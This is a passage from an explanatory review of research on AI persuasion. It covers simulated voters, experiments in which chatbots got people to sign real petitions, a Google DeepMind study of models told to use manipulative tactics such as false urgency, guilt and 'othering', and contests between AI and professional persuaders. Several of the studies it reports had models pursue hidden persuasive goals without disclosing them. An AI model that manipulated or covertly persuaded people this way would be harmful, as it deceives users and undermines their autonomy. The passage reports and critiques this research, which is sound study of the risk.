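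How easily simulated voters are persuaded can depend on which model plays them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then asked eight models to play the original poster and say whether each reply had changed their view. The best model, GPT-5.5, was wrong 41 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The task is hard, and human strangers might not do much better, but the models' errors were systematic. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the unsuccessful replies, and GLM-4.7 rejected about six in ten of the successful ones.

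Simulated voters may also conform too readily to others' opinions, which matters in a simulation where they read one another's posts. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) made "digital twins" of 341 people from an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. The people had rated a statement, seen other participants' ratings and then been able to revise their own. Each twin received the demographics and personality scores of the person it simulated and saw the same ratings. With 11 of the 12 models, the twins moved towards the group more consistently than the people had. The twins also predicted individual changes poorly, because how far a twin's belief moved was only weakly related to how far the person's had.

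### Tracing beliefs through a conversation

A simulated voter can end a conversation with a realistic opinion even if the way its opinion changed during the conversation was unrealistic. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion. The rest changed it a lot early on and then partly reverted.

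The researchers used these traces to design a different kind of simulated person, which stores a probability for the statement under discussion and for a few related beliefs. For the statement that social media make people stupid, a related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate claims, and each claim slightly raises or lowers the relevant probabilities. The language model then writes a reply expressing the updated beliefs.

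To test this design against ordinary simulated people, Moore and colleagues used a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". On average, the ordinary simulated people changed their ratings more in response to this persuader than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the simulated person's rating at 3 out of 100, while repetition took it to 92. When the researchers ranked the bad persuader against five leading models, it came first or second with the two ordinary kinds of simulated person and last with the new kind. A chatbot trained to persuade the ordinary kind might therefore end up repeating its claim instead of arguing for it.

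It is still unclear whether the new design is accurate. Moore and colleagues never tried the bad persuader on people, so they are assuming that people would resist it, though this is very plausible. They did test how well each kind of simulation predicted the final beliefs of real people with similar starting beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the new design, 0.145 for the ordinary kind, and 0.151 when one real person was used to predict another. The last figure is easier to beat than it seems, because a simulation that always gives a typical answer will usually be closer to a random person than another random person is. These results come from a single statement, and the researchers treat them as a pilot.

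### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test of simulated voters would randomly assign people to either a persuader or a control conversation, and put simulated copies of the same people through both conditions. Researchers would compare the human and simulated effects on candidate preference and stated vote choice across many messages. The human results would have to be too recent to be in the models' training data. The simulation would also have to predict the human effects better than simple forecasts do, such as one that assumes the same effect for every message. Researchers do not yet seem to have run such a test with candidates in a real election.

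It would have to be large, because noise in the human results limits how well any simulation can appear to do:

highest expected correlation = √(variance of the true effects ÷ (variance of the true effects + variance of the sampling error))

If the true effects of different messages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each effect is estimated from human participants with a standard error of 1 point, even a perfect simulation would have an expected correlation of only about 0.7 with the human results.

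Defenders of simulation mostly claim only that it can help researchers choose which treatments to test on people. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three published experiments on foreign-policy decisions. GPT-4o reproduced the direction of the human effect in all three when participants decided alone, and in five of six comparisons when they decided in groups. A review, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), cites research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, some of them unpublished, and was often more reliable than human experts.

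Predicting the direction of a persuasive message's effect is easy, because most messages move people at least slightly the intended way. Campaigns and safety researchers need to know which messages work best. The most encouraging evidence that a model can predict this comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who trained one to predict opinion change and made chatbots more persuasive to real people by using its predictions to choose replies. That model had learned from human reactions to a huge variety of messages, whereas Batistoni and colleagues' models had only a few treatments to learn from, and most simulated voters are given only a persona.

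Screening can also discard persuasive messages without researchers noticing, unless they test a random sample of the rejected messages on people. The human experiment that follows screening reveals only the opposite mistake, in which the simulation overrated a message.

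## Experiments that record political actions

Moving an opinion slider from 40 to 55 takes almost no effort. People can report a new opinion out of politeness or hold it too weakly to act on it, and many agree with a cause for years without doing anything for it. Research in other fields had already found that treatments don't always change attitudes and behavior together. Some researchers have therefore given participants a chance to take a political action after the conversation and recorded who took it.

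### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with UK adults, from September 2025 and March 2026. The experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, so about 3,200 people took part in both.

In each experiment, the software randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions. Six petitions appeared in both experiments, including ones for proportional representation, for letting asylum seekers work and against facial recognition. The other four appeared in only one. About four in five participants talked with a commercial model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The rest had a control conversation about a subject such as fluoride or recycling. The chats lasted seven minutes on average.

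The survey then asked whether the participant wished to sign. Those who said yes could open a separate petition page, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, not everyone who said yes in the survey.

Participants could also help the organization with money. In the first experiment, they could give it part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 and click on the screen up to 100 times, raising 3 pence for it with each click. At the end, they could move the money to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In the second experiment, they decided where 25 pence of charity money should go.

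| Action | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|
| Signed the petition, first experiment | +12.8 pp |
| Signed the petition, second experiment | +19.7 pp |
| Share of bonus donated, first experiment | +4.9 pp (about 8 pence) |
| Clicks to raise money, first experiment | +2.3 clicks (about 7 pence) |
| Kept the money with the organization, first experiment | +11.3 pp |
| Gave the 25 pence to the organization, second experiment | +6.1 pp |

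The clicking result is the weakest. It depends partly on a single petition, about child poverty, and is no longer statistically significant without it.

Dropout can't explain the effects on signing. After assignment, 4.0 percent of participants left the first experiment and 2.9 percent left the second. Assuming both groups lost the same share, the effects would still be about 8 and 16 percentage points even if everyone who left the persuasion group would have refused to sign and everyone who left the control group would have signed.

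The second experiment used newer models, different prompts and two new petitions, and any of these could account for its larger effect. The prompts probably do not explain all of the increase, because the effect of one prompt used in both experiments, which told the model to supply facts about the issue, rose from about 12 to about 16 points.

Some of the extra signatures may also have come from learning about the petition and being asked to sign, rather than from the model's persuasive skill. People in the control group had just spent several minutes on fluoride or recycling, while the others had heard about the cause and a model had asked them to sign. A third group that read a short description of the cause and a request to sign would have shown how many signatures came from the information and the request alone.

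### Eight ways to ask

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 |
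| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | About 19 on average for these four |
| Identity labeling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting that they did nothing | |
| Information on impact | Show how individual actions lead to results | |
| Information on the issue | Supply facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

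The last strategy is the information prompt that had worked best in the British policy experiments. Here too it was among the best at changing attitudes, but it produced the fewest signatures.

The differences between the strategies were statistically significant overall, but a comparison between any two has a margin of error of about 4 points. The combined strategy clearly beat the information prompt, but its 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could easily be due to chance. The choice of strategy mattered less for signing than for attitudes. The weakest strategy had two-thirds of the strongest one's effect on signing, whereas effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD.

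### Are the two effects unrelated?

Most evidence on what makes a chatbot persuasive comes from studies of attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested whether the conditions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. Their first experiment compared 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), and the correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signatures was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

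Both figures are close to zero, but 15 and eight are very small samples for a correlation. A standard way to approximate a confidence interval converts the correlation r, based on n conditions, into a quantity z whose uncertainty is easier to calculate:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives these intervals:

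| Experiment | Conditions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

The results are therefore compatible with a moderate negative relation, no relation or a fairly strong positive one. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they were calculated as if the conditions were independent, but the 15 in the first experiment share models and prompts. Estimating a correlation near zero to within 0.2 would take about 100 conditions. The abstract accurately reports "no evidence of a correlation", but a figure heading in the same paper states that the effects are uncorrelated, which the data can't support.

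Noise also pulls the measured correlation towards zero. Each condition's effect is an estimate from a limited number of people, a few hundred in the first experiment and about 1,000 in the second, and chance errors in the estimates blur any real pattern:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of attitude effects × reliability of signing effects)

Reliability is the share of the variation between conditions that reflects real differences. In the second experiment, the test for differences in signing between strategies gave a statistic of 22.4. Chance alone would produce about 7, so roughly (22.4 − 7) ÷ 22.4, or 69 percent, of the variation is real. If the attitude effects have a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 between the effects on attitudes and on signing would appear as about 0.39. The first experiment had only about 430 people per condition, so its estimates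 are noisier. If its true effects on signing had an SD of 2 points, the same true correlation would appear as about 0.30.

The narrow range of effects also makes a relation harder to see. All eight strategies raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, so the comparison is only among treatments that worked. Adding the control conversation as a ninth point, with an effect of zero on both outcomes by definition, would raise the correlation from 0.18 to roughly 0.6. That higher figure depends almost entirely on one point, but it reflects the fact that persuasive conversations raised both support and signing. An attitude study can therefore correctly show that a chatbot has an effect and still be a poor guide to which chatbot or prompt will get the most people to act.

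The results for the information prompt are better evidence of a mismatch than either correlation, because they come from comparing large randomized groups. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 points). In the second, its effect on signing was 4 points smaller than the average effect of the other strategies, with an interval from roughly 1 to 7.

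Participants' self-reported learning fits this pattern. Across the 15 conditions, average learning correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The approximate intervals, 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.62 to 0.39, don't overlap. But learning and support were both self-reported in the same questionnaire, so a pleasant conversation could have raised both.

### Conditions and individuals

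A correlation near zero across conditions does not mean that people's actions are unrelated to their opinions. In this invented example, two strategies are each tried on 100 people:

| Strategy | Support rose | Of these, signed | Support did not rise | Of these, signed | Total signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 40 | 12 | 60 | 6 | 18 |
| Plans | 10 | 5 | 90 | 13 | 18 |

Under both strategies, people whose support rose were at least three times as likely to sign as the others. Yet the facts strategy changed four times as many minds as the plans strategy and produced no more signatures. Choosing a strategy therefore requires comparing the rows. Testing whether a changed mind makes a person more likely to act requires a comparison within a row, but even that would not settle the question, because people already inclined to sign may also be readier to report more support.

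### Changing minds and mobilizing supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the mismatch with a distinction from political campaigns, between persuading the unconvinced and mobilizing people who already agree. On this reading, facts help to win over skeptics, while supporters need a reason to act now. Participants counted as supporters if they had rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale before the chat. The chats changed behavior mainly among supporters and attitudes mainly among everyone else. These analyses were exploratory, but a check suggested that the ceiling of the scale did not cause the pattern.

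A simpler explanation might account for many of the same results. Signing is a yes-or-no act, like the votes of the ten voters in the earlier example, so a skeptic who moves from 2 to 4 still won't sign, while a supporter at 6 may need only a small shift to do so. Facts could then have large effects on attitudes and few on signatures because they mostly move people who are far from signing. Persuasion and mobilization need not be separate mental processes for this to happen. Under either explanation, a campaign would want different conversations for opponents and for supporters who haven't yet acted.

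A model's effect on attitudes can also differ from its effect on actions in other ways. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Both kinds of argument changed beliefs substantially. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, the arguments against the theory had a large beneficial effect on the posts, while the arguments for it had little effect. Measuring only beliefs would have missed this difference, although nobody published the posts, so they only approximate a real action.

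### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether a model that uses manipulative tactics more often is also more successful. They tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, using tasks on finance, health and public policy. The policy task had 3,603 participants.

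Each policy participant received one of three proposals for their country. The proposals included work requirements for Medicaid (American public health insurance for people on low incomes), high-speed rail in Britain and a national minimum wage in India. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100. One group then talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive or invent facts. The comparison group turned over six cards with arguments for one side. The study therefore measures how much more a conversation persuades people than one-sided reading does. This is a harder test than in the petition experiments, where the comparison group had a chat about fluoride.

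Afterwards, participants could say that they were willing to sign an anonymous petition, and could donate some of a bonus ($3, £3 or ₹180) to a civic organization. The organizations were fictitious, and the researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. These are the shares who did each thing, with the shares whose beliefs changed for comparison:

| Outcome | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
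|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened, among those neutral or already on the persuader's side | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief changed sides, among opponents | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Willing to sign | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Donated | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |

The two models raised willingness to sign by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points compared with the cards. Donations differed by about 2.5 points for each model, which could be due to chance.

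The petition result is hard to interpret because participants saw only a petition that matched their own final view. Akbulut and colleagues describe the measure as signing in line with the model's goal. If they counted only those signatures, changing people's beliefs would raise the total by showing more people the petition that matched that goal. Assuming that nobody moved away from the persuader's side, about 69 percent of the card group and 77 percent of the group with the manipulative model would have ended on it. That difference would account for about 4 of the 6.7 points even if people were no more willing to sign. If they counted every signature, the total included some for petitions that opposed the model's goal.

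Indian participants were more willing than British and American ones to sign and to donate on policy questions, although their beliefs strengthened less often. American participants donated more than British ones. These comparisons combine the conversation and card conditions, so they describe how often people in each country act when asked, but don't establish that the model had a larger effect in one country than in another.

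The researchers measured how often the model manipulated separately from how well it worked. Another AI model checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering" (portraying a group as bad outsiders). It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent of replies from the other version. The two versions did not differ clearly on any outcome in the policy task. For willingness to sign, the gap was 1.6 points (interval about −2.4 to 5.5), so manipulation may still have helped somewhat.

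The tactics were also hard to identify. The checker was right 95 percent of the time on clear cases, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a set of mostly borderline ones. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, while those with othering tended to be more successful. These associations are weak evidence of which tactics work, because the researchers did not randomize individual tactics and a model may appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting.

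### How near is a petition to a vote?

Outcome measures can be ranked from opinions up to recorded votes, with observed actions just below votes. Signing a petition deserves that rank in one respect, because the person has to do something that involves a real organization. But its subject is further from a vote than a stated vote choice is, because a voter has to choose one candidate over the others, while someone who signs a petition for trees can still sign another for pigs.

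Participants could sign a petition within minutes of the conversation, on the same device, while a voter may have to act weeks later and travel to a polling station. Signing also gives the person's name to an organization. Someone who signs to seem consistent after agreeing with a chatbot doesn't have that reason to vote the same way in a secret ballot. The petition in the DeepMind study was anonymous, which reduces this pressure, but signing it also required less of people.

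Small donations are a useful measure because they cost participants money, but 8 pence out of a bonus received minutes earlier is a weak sign of commitment. Larger effects on giving are possible. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. However, giving to a children's charity is a very different decision from choosing a government.

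The petition results are most relevant to turnout, because the effects came mainly from people who already agreed but had not yet acted. Conversations have less room to increase voting than petition signing, because many supporters would vote anyway. If 70 percent of a candidate's supporters would vote anyway and a conversation persuades one in five of the rest, turnout among supporters who have the conversation rises by 6 points. The true share persuaded is probably far lower than one in five, because voting takes more effort than filling in a form. Facebook's reminder to vote raised turnout by far less than 6 points, though it was a brief message rather than a seven-minute conversation.

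The researchers also paid people to have these conversations. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. To test effects on turnout directly, researchers would offer conversations to randomly chosen registered voters and then check official records of who voted. They would also risk affecting a real election, which Lin and colleagues took care to avoid.

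## AI against human persuaders in the same experiment

The petition experiments compared a chatbot with a chat about fluoride, and the DeepMind study compared one with a set of cards. Campaigns already send people to hold persuasive conversations, so a chatbot's main advantage is that it is cheaper, unless it also persuades better than a canvasser.

Researchers can't settle this by taking an AI effect from one study and a human effect from another, because the studies may differ in their policies, participants or questions. In a fair contest, they draw all the listeners from one pool, assign them at random to a human or an AI, and keep the issues, the medium and the outcome measure the same. They also need a shared control group, although it drops out of the calculation of AI's lead:

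AI's lead = (AI − control) − (human − control) = AI − human

Researchers need the control group to tell whether an AI's 6-point lead is over human persuaders who move opinion by 1 point or by 20, which are very different results.

Even in a well-matched experiment, the result depends on who the human persuaders are. A random member of the public with no time to prepare and no reason to try hard is easy to beat. Whom researchers recruit, what they pay them for success and how long they let them prepare can each change the size of AI's lead.

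### Contests before 2026

In early experiments, AI and human persuaders were about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It reported the differences between AI and humans as Hedges' g, which is the difference in SDs, slightly corrected for small samples. The average was 0.02 in AI's favor, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25, that is half a point, with an interval from about −1 to 2.

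That average combines very different comparisons. Some studies had GPT-3 write short vaccination messages, while others had Claude 3.7 hold political conversations. Chance does not explain about three-quarters of the variation between the estimates. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, so the average excludes newer studies. Nearly half of the participants came from a single study. Chen and colleagues describe that study as comparing chatbots with short campaign videos, so the medium differed as well as the persuader.

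*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of the variation to the model, the format and the topic. The meta-analysis offers only weak support for this. Its combined model explains 82 percent of the variation between studies, but it fits six coefficients to 12 estimates. It also implies that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 models when format and topic are held constant, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may be overfitted, meaning that it fits chance features of these studies.

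One of the seven studies paid human persuaders for success. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; often cited under Philipp Schoenegger, the first author of an earlier version), people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

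| Condition | Correct answers (%) | Difference from taking the quiz alone (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2 | – |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0 | +7.8 |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4 | +12.2 |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4 | −7.8 |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1 | −15.1 |

Overall, quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9 percent of the time when a human was. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

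A second model, DeepSeek v3, did less well. People followed it 62.6 percent of the time and human persuaders 59.3 percent on the same types of question, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also fails one requirement of a fair test, because Liu and colleagues reused the human figure from the first experiment instead of running a new human condition.

A quiz is also a poor model of an election because few people are attached to a trivia answer, and the quiz takers stood to gain by accepting help from anyone who seemed to know more. The human persuaders had money at stake but no special skill, and they wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

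### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much larger comparison with stronger human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first released it in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and revised it in November. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations with either an AI or one of 295 human persuaders.

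The first three experiments covered ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. As each participant arrived, the software assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with an AI. Everyone typed in strict turns, and the persuasive chats had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with the information prompt. The outcome was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100.

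| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of the public recruited on Prolific | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World-championship debaters with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

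The tournament was a way to find naturally persuasive people, who are hard to identify from a few conversations. If results vary from one conversation to the next with an SD of 18 points, an average over ten conversations has a standard error of almost 6 points, probably far more than the difference between a good persuader and a mediocre one. Many winners of a single round would therefore have been lucky. Luck is less likely to carry someone through four rounds, so more of the final winners are likely to be skilled. AI's lead over the final winners was 2.6 points smaller than its lead over random laypeople.

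Experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points compared with the control group (interval 5.4 to 8.5). AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did, which implies an AI effect of about 12.8 points, nearly twice as large.

Nineteen canvassers may seem too few to represent a profession. The uncertainty in a group's average depends on the number of persuaders as well as the number of conversations:

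variance of the group's average ≈ (variance between persuaders ÷ number of persuaders) + (variance between conversations ÷ number of conversations)

If canvassers differ from one another with an SD of 2 points and conversations vary with an SD of 18 points, then 19 canvassers holding 1,000 conversations give a standard error of about 0.7 points. Ten times as many conversations with the same 19 canvassers would only reduce it to about 0.5. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences between persuaders, and its interval for AI's lead over the canvassers runs from 4.3 to 7.5 points. But the canvassers were all recruited from one firm, and if its staff are unusual, no statistical model can correct for that.

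In the first two experiments, participants who talked with an AI were less likely to drop out than those who talked with a human. The researchers calculated Lee bounds to check whether this difference produced the AI's lead. This method removes people from the group with less dropout, here the AI group, until both groups have retained the same share. Removing the most persuaded people gives the lowest plausible lead, and removing the least persuaded gives the highest. The AI was still ahead in the lowest estimates.

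### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

After losing the first contest, debaters received a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The tool gave them their first feedback on how persuasive they were, but the AI still beat them.

In the same experiment, some participants talked with an AI that the researchers had limited to the debaters' average message length and reply time in the first contest (51 words and 92 seconds). The estimated difference in persuasion between the coached debaters and this slower AI was 0.0 points. If that estimate is about as precise as the one for canvassers, a lead of 1.5 points for either side would still fit the data.

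Matching the lengths took some work, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers reset each model's target every day:

new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

For example, if a model had averaged 60 words after 40 percent of the conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. This makes the averages match at the end, although individual messages could be longer or shorter than a debater's.

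The constrained condition is the most informative part of the study because the researchers assigned it at random. The same models with the same goal lost their advantage over coached world-class debaters when they had to write less and reply more slowly. If the models had won through better judgment about what to say, or a warmer manner, they should have kept at least some of that advantage in 51-word messages. The result suggests that, message for message, they were about as persuasive as the debaters, and that their lead came from how much they could write in the time available.

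However, the experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. A participant who waits a minute and a half for every reply may lose interest, whatever the reply contains. To separate the two effects, an experiment could apply each limit alone, with one AI sending short messages immediately and another sending long messages after a delay.

### How many claims, and what they explain

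Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the constrained AI was less persuasive because it gave less information. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unconstrained AI. The constraint lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7 points, and participants found the slower, constrained AI more humanlike.

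The researchers then compared 13 human and AI conditions from the first two experiments. Conditions with more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variation in their effects. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94, with an approximate interval from 0.82 to 0.98 if the conditions are independent. In a second analysis, the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, and the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

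This relation is much tighter than the one in the earlier British experiments, but again the researchers did not randomize the number of claims, so it doesn't prove that claims cause persuasion. A persuader who makes 37 claims also writes more words, answers more objections and leaves fewer points unchallenged, and any of these would probably produce a similar relation across the 13 conditions. Persuasion can also increase the number of claims, since a participant who is starting to agree may ask questions that prompt more facts.

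The adjusted analysis also does not rule out other causes. The intervals from its two versions, with and without the constrained AI, extend as far as 3 points from zero, and a difference that large would be more than half of AI's lead over the debaters.

In this contest, the relation between claims and persuasion was about as strong among the human conditions as among the AI ones. This suggests that facts may make humans more persuasive too. Before the contest, Science News had quoted the AI researcher Jillian Fisher on why facts help chatbots persuade but not humans, and she suspected that people see humans as more fallible. There may be no such difference to explain, but the first two experiments included only four kinds of human persuader. With one data point for each, even a correlation of 0.94 is compatible with no relation.

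The information prompt does not help every model. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4.1 had an effect of 12.7 percentage points with it, compared with 17.1 with a plain instruction to persuade. If only the amount of information mattered, the information prompt should have worked at least as well, unless it somehow led GPT-4.1 to supply less or worse information.

In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's use of confident words such as "absolutely" and "completely" was associated with about 1.5 points of its 7.6-point lead. The estimate for word count was larger but much less certain. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance or randomize the wording, so it is weaker evidence than the speed limit provides.

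A direct test would hold length and delay fixed and randomly vary the number of facts. One AI could present a dozen findings in 250 words, while another developed two in the same space. If the message with more findings were several points more persuasive, that would be strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims. If the two were equally persuasive, the advantage would more likely come from the amount of argument.

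### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or a control AI, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had done well in the petition experiments.

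In the June version, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. People who talked with AI were 6 percentage points more likely to give anything than those who talked with a canvasser, and the donors among them also gave more. The November revision reports a gain from AI of 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, and describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

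Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive strategies the researchers asked about, including six that its instructions did not mention. The model may use a wide range of techniques without being told to. The ratings may also reflect a halo effect, in which people who liked a conversation, or had just given money because of it, rate everything about it more highly.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, an article for the research organization Forethought, reasonably objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary giving. AppcoUK's past donors gave an average of about £36.50 each, so the canvassers were used to winning much larger sums. The size of the effect in pence shouldn't be applied to real fundraising. The comparison between AI and canvassers is sounder, since both faced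 the same low stakes, but the result could still reverse if larger gifts depend more on personal trust.

### Did the rules favor AI?

Whether AI's speed was an unfair advantage depends on what the contest is supposed to measure. The constrained condition is the relevant one for testing whether models grasp argument better than people, and there they did no better than coached debaters. A campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, so the unconstrained result is the relevant one for predicting what the chatbot could do in a text conversation. Linch accurately describes the tie as a product of boosts for the humans and handicaps for the AI, but the researchers based the handicap on the debaters' measured pace and did not keep adding restrictions until the two sides were level.

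The medium is a more serious problem. Canvassers learn to persuade on doorsteps, where they can see a face, use their voice and show that they are listening. Typed chat removes much of this. The researchers reply that earlier experiments found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and none from adding high-quality listening to video conversations. They acknowledge that humans may still do better, or worse, in person.

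If AI wins by delivering more information, as they suggest, there is reason to expect a smaller gap in speech. The debaters produced 51 words in 92 seconds, or about 33 a minute, while people speak at roughly 150. Talking instead of typing would let humans deliver much more information, while a talking AI couldn't go much faster than its listener can follow. The contest shows that AI beats professionals in text, which campaigns use for some of their work, but it didn't test door-to-door canvassing.

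Some rules of the chat also slowed the humans. They could not start typing while their partner was writing, and they could not paste in text, so the canvassers' week of preparation gave them knowledge but no ready-made replies. The ban on pasting had a good purpose, to stop people from submitting AI-generated arguments. But a campaign volunteer who texts voters can normally paste in a prepared paragraph, and would deliver far more claims than these experts could. Since the amount of information seems to have decided the contest, AI's lead over a well-organized texting team may be smaller than 5 points.

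Participants were also strangers to their persuaders, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour to take part. Payment may have made participants more willing to read the messages, which could have increased the effects of both sides. This doesn't by itself explain why AI won, since both sides faced the same paid audience. But if few people would read long, factual messages without being paid, shorter human messages might lose less of their effect in ordinary life, and AI's lead would be smaller.

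Tadepalli accepts that AI beats experts in studies but argues that it has not shown the same advantage outside them. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships and influencing large audiences, and places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. Both views are consistent with the contest, which measured the effect of a single conversation on an assigned subject and found in a later follow-up that the effects of both AI and human persuaders had faded substantially within months.

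The researchers also warn that although the AI was more persuasive than strangers, it may not be more persuasive than people the listener already knows and trusts. This matters for elections because much political talk takes place between friends, relatives and colleagues. The experiment also did not involve candidates, and the researchers list vote choice among the outcomes for which the result might be different. A friend's opinion may count for more on a candidate than on the pension age, since voters have to judge a candidate's character as well as the facts.

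## Comparisons with campaign advertising and canvassing

Most campaign messages are much shorter than the chatbot conversations in those contests. Voters see advertisements, receive mail and phone calls, and talk briefly with canvassers at their doors. Political scientists have measured the effects of these messages for decades, and journalists and researchers now use the results as a benchmark for chatbots.

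### Advertisements tested in surveys

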